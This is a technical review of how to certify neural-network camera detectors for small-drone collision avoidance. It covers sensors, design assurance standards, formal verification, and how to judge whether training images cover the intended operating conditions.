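# Certifying neural-network vision for collision avoidance in small drones: judging whether the training images are complete, representative and unbiased

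## Cameras, collision avoidance and design approval for small drones

A small drone is an unmanned aircraft, under US rules one weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg), that usually flies at low altitude to inspect power lines, survey land or carry parcels. Much of this work requires flying beyond the pilot's sight, so equipment has to spot other aircraft in time to steer clear of them, as a pilot would in a crewed aircraft. Engineers call this detect and avoid. One lightweight way to provide it is a camera joined to a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. An aviation authority that approves such equipment needs evidence that the design is sound, and the images are part of the design. If they leave out low sun, or show hardly any aircraft against forest, the network may be weak in those conditions, and inspecting its code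 will not reveal the weakness. How to judge whether the images are complete, representative and unbiased remains unsettled in aviation safety.

### Why a radio receiver is not enough

US rules currently require a drone pilot to keep the drone in sight, watch the airspace around it and give way to all other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review of small drones by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters among the aircraft that often share the airspace below 500 feet (150 m) with drones. An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight needs a waiver, and the application must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that a general rule to replace these case-by-case waivers was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

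Collision avoidance cannot depend on the crewed aircraft's pilot. Klang (2022), in *Evaluation of Avoidance Maneuvers Using SARA PANCAS DAA System*, a developer's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), argued that small drones are too small for other pilots to see and avoid. Small drones are also slow, so a faster aircraft can approach from behind or the side as easily as from ahead, and the drone needs a long time to get out of its way. The drone's equipment therefore has to cover all directions at long range and weigh very little.

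A radio receiver does this well for many encounters. Most crewed aircraft in busy airspace carry ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a transmitter that broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up the signal from miles away, and most of the 1,000-odd waivers the FAA had granted by December 2025 rely on it.

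The main difficulty is non-cooperative aircraft, which the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice on the proposed rule, defines as aircraft that are not actively broadcasting their location through ADS-B or an approved alternative. Some, such as gliders and balloons, have no electrical system to run a transmitter. Crop dusters and some helicopters fly low, outside the airspace where the transmitter is compulsory, and certain military and police flights are allowed to switch it off. Other drones are also a concern because the FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit ADS-B, which could swamp the frequencies. Even a cooperative aircraft can go undetected when a hill blocks its signal or someone jams the satellite navigation that ADS-B relies on. US Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable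 solution for drones. A sensor on or near the drone therefore has to directly detect any intruder, meaning an aircraft that comes close enough to matter.

### Camera, radar and microphone

Radar works in the dark and is less affected than a camera by changes in the weather, but it tends to be heavy for a small drone, as Dolph, Minwalla and colleagues note in the NASA paper *Detection and Tracking of Aircraft in the Far-Field*. Putting the radar on the ground avoids the extra weight but limits the drone to one area. Microphones, which Klang fitted to a 15-pound drone, are light and pick up sound from every direction. They give the rough direction of an aircraft, and its type if the sound of its propeller matches one in a library, but wind and road traffic interfere.

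Cameras are light too, though the computer that processes their images adds weight. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) flew a camera-only system on a six-rotor drone. Its six cameras covered 220 degrees horizontally and, with the computer, navigation unit and casing, weighed about 1.6 kg. *Flight testing autonomous detect and avoid technology for drones*, by Hughes, gives the manufacturer's range figures for Casia, a commercial camera system, as 1.2 km on average and 1.9 km at best.

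A camera shows an intruder's shape and measures its direction precisely. Its distance has to be inferred, because a small aircraft nearby and a large one far away can look the same size in the image. A Casia unit that misclassified a Boeing 737 as a light aircraft would estimate it to be much closer than it is. Fog and cloud block a camera's view, and birds can look like aircraft.

In the fairest comparison, *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, Ellis and Jennings (2024) mounted one camera system and two radars on the same helicopter and flew 80 test points against two other aircraft. Average detection ranges for all three sensors agreed with the makers' specifications, but ranges varied widely between encounters. On average, the sensors first detected the other aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before closest approach, which leaves little time if a person on the ground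 has to decide what to do. Because the helicopter was full-sized, the trial did not show how vibration and abrupt pitching on a small drone would affect the same sensors.

In simulations for ASSURE's *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, detection range and field of view did more than any other sensor property to keep drones clear of traffic. With a camera, a longer lens increases range but narrows the field of view. Dolph and colleagues cite an earlier trial on a military drone in which the average detection range was 1.48 km with a 5 mm lens and 2.14 km with an 8 mm lens.

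### From image to manoeuvre

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public description of a camera system built around a neural network. It came from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. The system was intended for light aeroplanes, helicopters and air taxis flying by day, and was meant to supplement an existing collision-avoidance system rather than replace it. The order of the steps carries over to a small drone, but the powerful camera and computer may not.

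A camera in the nose takes a 12-megapixel colour image (4,290 by 2,800 pixels). Ordinary software masks any part of the aircraft itself that is in view and evens out brightness and contrast. It then cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, because the computer's memory limits how much the network can process at once. Covering the whole image takes 54 tiles, in nine columns and six rows.

Each tile then goes to a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer. The network returns a set of boxes, each with a corner position, a width and height, a category such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. This network is the learned detector, and the rest of the system is conventional software. If the confidence value were a true probability, seven in ten detections with a confidence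 of 0.7 would be correct, but Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks commonly fail this test.

A tracker subtracts the aircraft's own movement, then links boxes across successive images. A new box starts a tentative track, and further boxes in the expected place confirm it. If the detector misses the intruder for a few images, the tracker can extend the track along its predicted path, but it deletes the track if no more boxes appear. The system outputs only confirmed tracks, perhaps once a second, as a list with category, relative position, size, time to collision and the uncertainty of each.

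In the EASA and Daedalean design, the avoidance logic merges the tracks with other traffic data and passes them to a pilot's display or a flight computer. On the drone of Kapoor and colleagues, a controller acts without a pilot. It uses the distance to the intruder, and how fast that distance is shrinking, to compute whether the drone is heading out of a safe region. It then makes the smallest change of speed and heading that keeps the drone inside. The controller can mathematically guarantee separation only if it always has the intruder's position, and its designers concede that a camera does not always provide it.

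### How the detector learns and how it errs

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. Developers collect images and label each one with the correct answer, which is a box around every aircraft and the aircraft's category. The labels come from people or measuring instruments, and both sources introduce errors. The training program runs an image through the network, measures the gap between the output and the label as a single number, calculates how much each weight contributed to the gap, and adjusts all the weights slightly to narrow it. It repeats this with more images until the gap stops shrinking.

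A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back a test set of images and measure the finished detector on it. They use a separate validation set to choose between versions during training. If they repeatedly use the test set to pick the best version, its result loses its value as evidence of how the detector will do on new images.

A neural network learns to recognise aircraft from whatever patterns accompany the labels in its training images, without an engineer specifying that an aircraft has wings or often appears as a dark speck against a bright sky. These patterns, called learned image features, may not hold elsewhere. In simulations by Kapoor and colleagues, 605 of 6,000 encounters ended too close when the intruder was above the horizon, compared with 5,466 of 6,000 when it was below the horizon, against the ground. In real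 flights, the counts were none of six and four of six, respectively. These figures describe the whole system, including avoidance, so they do not settle whether the training images were at fault or a speck against trees is just harder to find, a difficulty that better training images would not fix.

A detector can make two kinds of error. It misses a detection when an aircraft is in view but it returns no box for it, and it raises a false alarm when it returns a box where there is no aircraft. Lowering the confidence threshold lets it detect more faint aircraft, but also produces more false alarms from birds and scraps of cloud. Missing a real threat is the more serious error. In a hazard analysis for crewed aircraft, Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced failure to detect traffic while a threat is present as "hazardous", one class above the "major" rating they give to spurious alerts during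 take-off and landing. False alarms also carry some risk for a drone, because they trigger unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres and a drone at 400 feet has little height to lose.

### A target a few pixels wide

A drone flying at 50 knots straight towards a light aircraft doing 120 knots closes at 170 knots, or about 87 metres per second, so a warning 20 seconds ahead requires detection at about 1,750 m. If the 4,290 pixels of the EASA and Daedalean camera span 60 degrees, an assumed but ordinary field of view, each degree gets 71.5 pixels. A fuselage 1.5 m wide, seen head-on at 1,750 m, spans 0.049 degrees, or about 3.5 pixels. The wings extend farther across the image, but edge-on they are only a fraction of a pixel high and blur into the background.

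Twenty seconds is a fairly short warning. Dolph and colleagues quote a Canadian working group's recommendation that the warning come at twice the time needed for the evasive manoeuvre plus 15 seconds, a margin that allows for a remote pilot and the radio link. A 20-second warning would then leave only 2.5 seconds for the manoeuvre. A ten-second manoeuvre would need 35 seconds of warning, so the camera would have to detect the aircraft at about 3 km, where the same fuselage is two pixels wide. An automatic system can act later, but the distance between the aircraft still shrinks by 87 m for every second the tracker spends confirming a track.

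Existing detectors need more pixels than this. Kapoor and colleagues put the minimum for reliable tracking at 14 pixels along the diagonal of the intruder's frontal view. With their cameras, a helicopter with a 4.27 m frontal diagonal reaches 14 pixels at about 700 m, eight seconds before impact at the speeds above. The sharper camera in the example would increase this to about 1,250 m and 14 seconds.

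At such sizes an aircraft has hardly any recognisable shape. It stands out by a slight difference in brightness from its surroundings, which depends on the sun, the haze, the colour of its paint and the background. Cima and colleagues reproduce an image in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel out of 12 million. Close-range photographs of aircraft, however many, would be poor training data for detecting an aircraft that small.

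### What it means to approve a design

Approving a design means accepting, before any particular flight, that equipment built to it will do its job safely in the conditions its makers intend it for. The approval covers every copy. Unlike a broken wire in one drone, a design error is present in all of them and can remain hidden until particular circumstances expose it.

Measured performance covers only the encounters that were tried. Ellis and Jennings regard flight testing as the ultimate validation of a detect and avoid system, while Klang calls its results good but incomplete evidence, because money, time and safety limit what anyone can fly. The Casia trials that Hughes describes show why both are right. The manufacturer recorded 16,000 encounters in three years, all over the desert within 100 miles of Reno, Nevada. The aircraft flew at different altitudes and never head-on, because a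 true collision course is too dangerous to fly. Simulation covered collision courses, and customers flew in other places. Another thousand encounters over the same desert would add little evidence about how well the system detects a grey aircraft above wet woodland.

Design quality supports confidence in how the equipment will behave in untested cases. It comes from development assurance, the planned and documented work of finding and removing design errors. Engineers write down what the equipment must do, derive each part from those requirements, then review it and test it against them. In conventional software they can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but they cannot trace one to an individual weight in a neural network.

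Cima and colleagues describe a development process that replaces the link with work on the data. Engineers first set requirements for the images, then collect and label them, train the network and evaluate it on the test set. They transfer the network to the flight computer and check that its performance has not degraded. Finally, an independent reviewer verifies that the images met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly throughout. The process has no regulatory force of its own, and its last check depends on someone having specified what a sufficient set of images would contain.

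## Why a learned detector is hard to assess for design quality

A pump manufacturer can test enough pumps to state a failure rate per flight hour, but engineers cannot put a failure rate on design errors they have not found. Development assurance is therefore based on how thoroughly the developers looked for such errors, and they have to be more thorough when an error could do more harm.

### How hazards set the level of rigour

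Certification work begins with the whole aircraft, as Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace*. Engineers follow ARP4761, the industry's guidance on safety assessment, to list the ways each function could fail and grade the effects as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. They then follow its companion, ARP4754, to design the system and give each part a development assurance level. Level A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, requires the most evidence. Level D is for parts whose failure would have a minor effect, and level E is for those whose failure would have none.

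The same component can need different design assurance levels in different products. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical camera system that uses the same neural network in three products to read the signs beside runways and taxiways. If the system only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, who can see them anyway, level D is enough. It needs level C if it can also brake the aircraft when the pilot ignores a warning, and level B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot.

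In the hazard analysis of their traffic detector, Cima and colleagues compared a version that advises a pilot with one that serves a fully autonomous aircraft:

| Failure of traffic detection | Advice to a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss indicated, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Loss indicated, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss not indicated, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
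| Loss not indicated, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A pilot who knows that the system has failed goes back to searching the sky. If it fails without warning, the pilot may not spot the threat in time. Nobody is looking out from the autonomous aircraft, and the analysis assumes that neither air traffic control nor another avoidance system will keep the two aircraft apart.

The ratings apply only partly to small drones, because Cima and colleagues had larger aircraft in mind. They rate misleading detections on an autonomous aircraft as catastrophic, since a false alarm could make it dive close to the ground. A small drone that did this would usually destroy only itself, because nobody is aboard. But failing to detect a helicopter would endanger the people in it. If a regulator rated that failure as catastrophic or hazardous, the detector would need level A or B. Bezzecchi, Fabre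 and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no learned components at those levels.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes reach a high assurance level by combining two independent parts built to a lower one. Luettig and colleagues doubt that this works for neural networks, because nobody has shown how to prove that two networks are independent. Two detectors with different internal structures could both miss aircraft against forest if their developers trained them on the same images.

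### From requirement to code and back

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, governs how developers show that a program is right for its software level. Developers write requirements in layers. A high-level requirement might be that the system warns of any tracked aircraft less than 20 seconds from collision. Low-level requirements then give the formula for time to collision, the units and what the program does when the distance is growing. A programmer writes code for each low-level requirement, and a reviewer can trace any requirement to the lines that fulfil it and any line back to its requirement.

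Developers derive tests from the requirements, such as aircraft at 19, 20 and 21 seconds, and add abnormal inputs such as a negative distance. They then measure which parts of the code the tests executed. If some lines never ran, the likely explanation is a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. This measurement, called structural coverage, helps show that the software does what its requirements call for and nothing else. At level D, developers need only the high-level requirements. From level C upwards, they also need low-level requirements and structural coverage, both of which Dmitriev and colleagues found problematic for a neural network.

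### Where the link breaks

Nobody has specified what an aircraft looks like in pixels. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements for their sign-reading network. It had to take an image of 128 by 128 pixels, find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, return a box and a category for each, and be right at least 95% of the time. A tester can check all of these requirements, but they specify only the result, not the pattern of pixels that makes something a sign, even though the FAA publishes a standard for the signs' colours and layout. Aircraft come in far more shapes and colours than signs, and no standard defines how one looks at two kilometres in haze.

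This limit is practical rather than logical. An engineer can write explicit rules for spotting a dark speck against a bright sky. But according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), trained networks often do far better than such methods on images, which is why developers accept the trouble of getting them approved.

A trained network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The code that runs it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and a reviewer can easily trace that code to a requirement. Gariel and colleagues name five things that determine the output: the training code, the weights before training, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the image, which is the only one that changes in flight. A reviewer who reads only the flight code therefore sees little of what determines whether the network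 detects an aircraft.

Aviation already approves programs that read their settings from a separate file, and DO-178C has a category for such files. But a neural network's weights are harder to explain than ordinary settings. An engineer can say what an ordinary setting, such as a warning threshold of 20 seconds, is for. A single weight has no such purpose because it affects the response to aircraft, clouds and birds alike, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights.

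Some tools can partly explain a network's detections. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most influenced a detection, so a developer can check that the network responded to the aircraft and not to its surroundings. Cima and colleagues suggest such methods for investigating a detector that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. That error illustrates the lack of traceability, since no requirement would mention traffic cones and no line of code is at fault. The tools help less when the network misses an aircraft. A zoomed-in picture can confirm a detection, but explaining why the network returned nothing is harder.

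Structural coverage does not help either. A conventional program might have a separate branch for images with low sun. If no test includes low sun, that branch never runs and the coverage report shows the gap. A neural network has no such branch and runs the same arithmetic for every image, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can give 100% coverage.

Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting neurons, the network's small computing units, instead of lines of code. In many networks a neuron passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into zero, so it is effectively on or off, and a test set can aim to switch every neuron both on and off. A handful of images may do that, but the network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, and even 300 such neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Luettig and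 colleagues cite studies in which neuron counts did not cover behaviour the way line counts do for ordinary code.

If neither the requirements nor the code determines what the detector will do, the training data largely does. Dmitriev's team therefore treated their training images as part of the requirements. Colleagues reviewed the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would a written specification, and checked them against the text requirements. On this basis, the team concluded that their network could meet the level D objectives of DO-178C. Luettig and colleagues likewise give the data the role that low-level requirements have in conventional software.

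The sign-reading project also shows how a flaw in the data becomes a flaw in the design. Early versions of the network failed some tests, most often because there were too few training images of a particular condition or because the automatically generated labels had inaccurate boxes. The team enlarged the set of simulator images from 100 to 500, and the finished network scored above 99%. That score is weak evidence of performance at a real airport, because the team had alternated between testing and retraining and had only about 50 real photographs. The diagnosis of the early failures is more useful, because it traced them to images and labels that a programmer reading the code would never have examined.

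Training data are an incomplete specification because many different networks can fit the same examples but disagree about a new image. Two training runs that start from different weights may produce such networks. Not every missed aircraft is due to a fault in the data, since some appear only a pixel or two wide. A reviewer therefore has to separate the weaknesses that better training images would fix from those that require a better camera or a narrower set of permitted conditions.

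SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" prepared with the European standards body EUROCAE, compared existing standards with how developers build learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence on its own. Its concerns include whether the training data are sufficient, how to limit unintended behaviour, and how to connect a component whose performance is statistical to conventional systems. EASA and the FAA endorsed these concerns, and SAE and EUROCAE began work on a new standard, ED-324.

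### The network as an imperfect sensor

A serious objection is that aviation relies on many devices that are sometimes wrong, and nobody traces each reading of a radio altimeter to a requirement. Engineers measure how large the errors are and how often they occur, then design the rest of the system to tolerate them. Cima and colleagues themselves describe the detector as a sensor that approximates the right answer, and say the tracker smooths out its mistakes as it would with any noisy instrument.

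Luettig and colleagues give two precedents for regulators accepting statistical evidence. For one use of satellite navigation, the position must be within 0.124 nautical miles (230 m) with 95% probability. For automatic landing in poor visibility, one accepted method is to fly at least 46 successful approaches, spread over three airport installations and a range of aircraft weights and winds.

The comparison holds only if the errors behave as the tracker's design assumes. Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in one image out of ten. If each miss is independent of the last, the detector will miss all five images in only one of every 100,000 five-image sequences on average, and the tracker can bridge the shorter gaps. But if the detector misses grey aircraft against wet woodland, the next image shows the same aircraft and background, and the detector may miss it every time. Cima and colleagues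 distinguish isolated errors, which may vanish when a single pixel changes, from errors caused by thin training data, which tend to persist from image to image. An assessor cannot tell from a good average over all conditions which kind of error a detector makes.

Gariel and colleagues add a reason for treating cameras differently from radar. A radar sends out its own pulse, and engineers understand the physics of each step, from transmitting the pulse to separating its echo from noise. The echo's travel time gives the distance, which helps to distinguish an aircraft from the ground behind it. Engineers can therefore predict the radar's performance from its parts. A camera depends on whatever light reaches it, and sun, weather, paint and background vary in more ways than anyone can practically model, so the developer has to train a network on images and assess the whole system statistically.

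This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it slightly overstates the contrast. The radars that Ellis and Jennings flew also had widely varying detection ranges, so knowing the physics does not make every encounter predictable. But engineers can use physics to decide which conditions to vary in a test. The landing trials cover weight and wind because those are known to affect a landing. Engineers cannot be sure which conditions matter for a learned detector, and few would have included traffic cones. Treating the network as a sensor is reasonable once someone has measured its errors in all the relevant conditions, which requires a suitable set of images.

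### What mathematical proof can settle

Formal verification uses a program to analyse a network's arithmetic and prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody tested. It has worked on networks for collision avoidance, though these choose a manoeuvre and do not process images. The best-known examples, the ACAS Xu networks, each have 300 neurons and take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved several properties of these networks, for example that every input in a certain region produces the same advice.

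Such networks, unlike image detectors, also have a complete list of right answers. The designers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, computed a huge table with the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and speed. Researchers then trained networks to reproduce the table in less memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used simplified versions of the tables and compared a network's answer with every entry. Their best designs got at least 97% right, and a small additional table supplied the correct answers for the rest. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, but this check does not cover the values between the points.

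No one could compile such a table for images. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels, the size that the EASA and Daedalean detector processes, contains 786,432 numbers. Each number can be one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible tiles has about 1.9 million digits, and nearly all of those tiles look like random noise. In 2023, Gariel and colleagues identified two obstacles to proofs about vision: the methods did not scale to large networks, and nobody could formally state a property such as "performs well regardless of weather".

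Network size is becoming less of an obstacle to verification. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. The winner also scored points on an aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, which was part of a smaller track.

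Verification of object detectors has advanced less. The competition's main detector problem uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector, with images of 52 by 52 pixels, about one hundredth of the data in a 512-pixel tile. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on the previous year's contest, describes the same image size and simplification. Even with small images, proofs can be hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classified 83.5% of its 32-pixel test images correctly, but a proof that slight changes to the pixels would not change its answer succeeded for only 66% of the images.

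It is still hard to state the property to be proved. In the YOLO problem, the program starts from one image and tries to prove that the detector will still find the same object after any small change in pixel values. Another problem in the 2026 competition is closer to physical conditions because the camera moves or turns, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs like these are useful because they can rule out a detector that loses an aircraft because of faint electronic noise, but they do not cover a different aircraft seen an hour later in haze.

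Some researchers widen the range of images a proof can cover by placing a second network, called a generator, in front of the first. The generator draws an image from a few numbers, such as the position of an aircraft on a taxiway and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. One proof can then cover a whole range of positions and surroundings. However, the proof applies only to images the generator can draw, so it does not cover haze if the generator's own training images contained none.

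## Completeness: whether the images cover the conditions of flight

Checking whether a set of images contains enough haze, low sun or gliders requires a written statement of the conditions the detector must handle, called the operational design domain (ODD). It names measurable conditions, called operating parameters, and gives a range for each. The car industry devised the idea for self-driving systems that work only in stated conditions, such as on certain roads or by day. In aviation, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the ODD of a learned component also includes how often parameter values occur and how the range of one parameter depends on another.

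EASA counts a data set as complete if it "sufficiently" covers the whole ODD. Developers decide what is sufficient and write it into their data requirements. A claim of completeness therefore depends on the list of conditions and the measure of coverage, and a poor choice of either can make an inadequate set of images look complete.

### From the planned flight to the data requirements

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts with the whole aircraft. Engineers define all the foreseeable conditions in which it must operate, then assign part of that range to each subsystem and finally to the neural network. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as rain or the brightness of the scene. Others describe the aircraft's state, such as altitude and roll angle, or the health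 of its equipment, including whether the aircraft must keep working with a failed sensor.

The network can cover a narrower range of conditions than the whole system. In one take-off example, a learned component has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the network to sea level and above. Another part of the system then has to handle airports below sea level.

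*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through the steps for a camera that finds the runway during a landing. It first describes the approach with six numbers: the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles, or about 150 m to 5.6 km), the sideways and vertical angles of the path, and the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. It then makes the task easier by requiring that the runway have striped threshold markings, that it be the only one the aircraft could be approaching, and that nothing be in front of the runway.

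At this stage, the operational design domain (ODD) still describes flight conditions, which have to be translated into properties of the images the network receives. Part of this translation is geometric, because the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length determine where the runway appears in the image and how large it is. Weather has to be expressed as something measurable in an image, such as a range of brightness or contrast.

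Haze shows how this can work for an intruder. Visibility is roughly the distance at which a dark object's contrast with the sky falls to 2%. In even haze the contrast falls exponentially, so at distance *d* and visibility *V* it is

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−3.9*d*/*V*</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the contrast close up. An aircraft that is 50% darker than the sky has a contrast of 34% at 2 km when the visibility is 20 km, but only 10% when it is 5 km. A developer can therefore turn a requirement about weather into one about contrast. Distance has to stay in the ODD as well, since an aircraft at 1 km in 5 km visibility has the same contrast as one at 2 km in 10 km visibility but is twice as wide in the image.

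Cappi and colleagues also asked which features a person looks for when identifying a runway in an image. Some, such as its four-sided outline, are essential. Others, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be absent. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference, so the images have to include many colours. The importance of a feature changes with distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a stretch of motorway cannot be seen from a few kilometres away. For an aircraft 3.5 pixels wide, the useful features would be little more than contrast, size and movement.

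The last step turns the ODD into requirements for the images. Cappi and colleagues wrote four: the source of the images must suit the task, the images must cover the ODD, their proportions must match those of the ODD, and the labels must be accurate. To cover the ODD, they generated aircraft positions throughout the approach and chose airports around the world whose surroundings included grass, snow, dirt, cities, water and mountains.

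The team then narrowed the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced most of the synthetic images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removed the restriction. Narrowing an ODD to fit the available images is legitimate as long as the operating limits narrow with it, so a drone whose detector was trained without images of haze should not fly in haze.

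### An ODD for a low-flying drone

A first draft for a small drone that inspects power lines by day could have eight parameters with five values each. The limits here are examples, and a real project would derive them from the drone's route, speed and camera.

| Operating parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Intruder type | light aeroplane, helicopter, glider, balloon, small drone |
| Distance | under 500 m, 500–1,000 m, 1,000–1,500 m, 1,500–2,000 m, 2,000–3,000 m |
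| Aspect (the side of the intruder in view) | head-on, front quarter, side, rear quarter, tail-on |
| Background | clear sky, cloud, woodland, fields, buildings |
| Sun | behind the camera, to the side, overhead, in the picture, hidden by cloud |
| Haze (visibility) | over 30 km, 20–30 km, 10–20 km, 5–10 km, 3–5 km |
| Season | spring, summer, autumn, winter without snow, winter with snow |
| Lens state | clean, film of dust, water drops, condensation, scratched |

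A small drone is more likely to see an intruder against terrain than the larger aircraft for which the EASA and Daedalean system is meant. Few hills reach the height of a light aeroplane cruising at 3,000 feet, so an intruder at the same level usually appears against sky. From a drone at 100 m, an intruder flying at 150 m and 1,750 m away is only 1.6 degrees above the horizontal. A hill 5 km away that rises about 240 m above the ground under the drone would put the intruder against trees or rock.

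The drone's low speed changes which views of other aircraft matter. Two aircraft on a collision course keep a constant bearing from each other, so their speeds across the line between them are equal. If the drone flies at 50 knots and the intruder at 120, the intruder's nose can point at most 25 degrees away from the drone, because sin 25° is about 50/120. A fast intruder on a collision course therefore appears nearly head-on, which is its smallest view, whichever direction it comes from. Two light aeroplanes of equal speed, by contrast, can collide at any angle. The drone's ODD still includes side and tail views because an aircraft may turn, and because balloons and other drones are slow.

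The condition of the lens also matters more for a drone than for a light aircraft, whose pilot can wipe the camera during the pre-flight walk-round. A drone that takes off from an unattended box may make dozens of flights before anyone looks at its lens.

### Counting the combinations

Eight parameters with five values each give 5<sup>8</sup>, or 390,625, combinations. A balloon looks much the same from every side, so 62,500 of these combinations are redundant, which leaves 328,125. At 100 images for each, a developer would need almost 33 million images, most of them showing situations that hardly ever occur.

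Counting single values is far easier, but it is far too lenient. The table contains 40 values, and five images can cover them all if each has a different value of every parameter. One image might show a helicopter against woodland on a clear day, and another a glider in front of a cloud in haze. The set would score 100% even though it had no image of a helicopter in haze.

Pairwise coverage lies between the two. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 combinations of values, which makes 700 value pairs. A single image covers 28 of them, so covering all 700 takes at least 25 different conditions, and in practice a well-chosen set of a few dozen is enough. Including every value pair in 100 images could take as few as 2,500 images, which is feasible for a small company.

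Covering every pair of values can still leave out most combinations of three. There are 7,000 such combinations, and each image covers 56 of them, so a set of 40 conditions that covers every pair covers at most 2,240, under a third. The set could include a helicopter against woodland, a helicopter with the sun in the picture, and woodland with the sun in the picture, but never all three together.

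Software testers accept such gaps because they assume that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. That is doubtful for a detector of distant aircraft. Distance, haze, background and sun all affect the same faint contrast, so the detector may find an aircraft when any two of them weaken that contrast but miss it when a third does too. A sensible compromise is to cover all 625 combinations of those four parameters, but only pairs of values elsewhere.

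A large number of images may cover few conditions. A minute of video at ten frames per second gives 600 images of the same aircraft and sky, taken through the same lens. Cappi and colleagues faced the same problem with runways. Thousands of images of each runway would be too alike, while a few dozen would miss many of the extremes.

### Bins and distances

All of these counts sort images into bins, but the images in a bin can cluster at one end of its range. In the most distant bin of the drone ODD, the head-on fuselage from the earlier example is three pixels wide at 2,000 m and two at 3,000 m. A thousand images at 2,050 m would fill the bin without covering the harder cases near 3,000 m.

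A geometric measure avoids this by treating each image as a point, with its parameter values as coordinates, and checking which parts of the ODD have a point nearby. The crudest version draws a convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents, around all the points and counts everything inside as covered. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this counts far too much as covered. They removed one region from a set of collision-avoidance data and tested whether different methods would wrongly include it. The convex hull included 54.7% of the test points from the empty region, while their own method included 4.2%.

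Their method gives every recorded point a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The width of the bell depends on the gaps between neighbouring points. The scores α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>N</sub> at any location combine as

α = 1 − (1 − α<sub>1</sub>)(1 − α<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − α<sub>N</sub>)

so two neighbours that each contribute 0.6 give 0.84. A location belongs to the region if its combined score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets with held-out data so that, for example, no more than about one valid record in ten falls outside.

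Christensen and colleagues designed this method to derive an ODD from recordings when experts cannot write one, but comparing the derived ODD with a written one also measures how much of the written ODD the recordings cover. With 622,110 recorded states of a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the derived region contained only about 60% of the test points that lay within the known ODD, because the recordings included no states from large parts of it.

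The method has two drawbacks for images. It needs parameters with a meaningful distance between values, and no such distance exists between woodland and buildings. It also becomes harder to tune as the number of parameters grows. In a sparse artificial example with five parameters, the overlap between the derived and the true ODD was at most 3% with one setting for the width of the bells and up to 59% with another. Tuning it for the eight parameters of the drone ODD would probably be harder still. A practical combination is to measure distance, haze and sun angle geometrically within each pair of categories.

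| Measure | Full coverage of the drone ODD | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 values | any combination |
| Value pairs | 700 pairs | three or more conditions together |
| All combinations | 390,625 combinations | variation within a bin |
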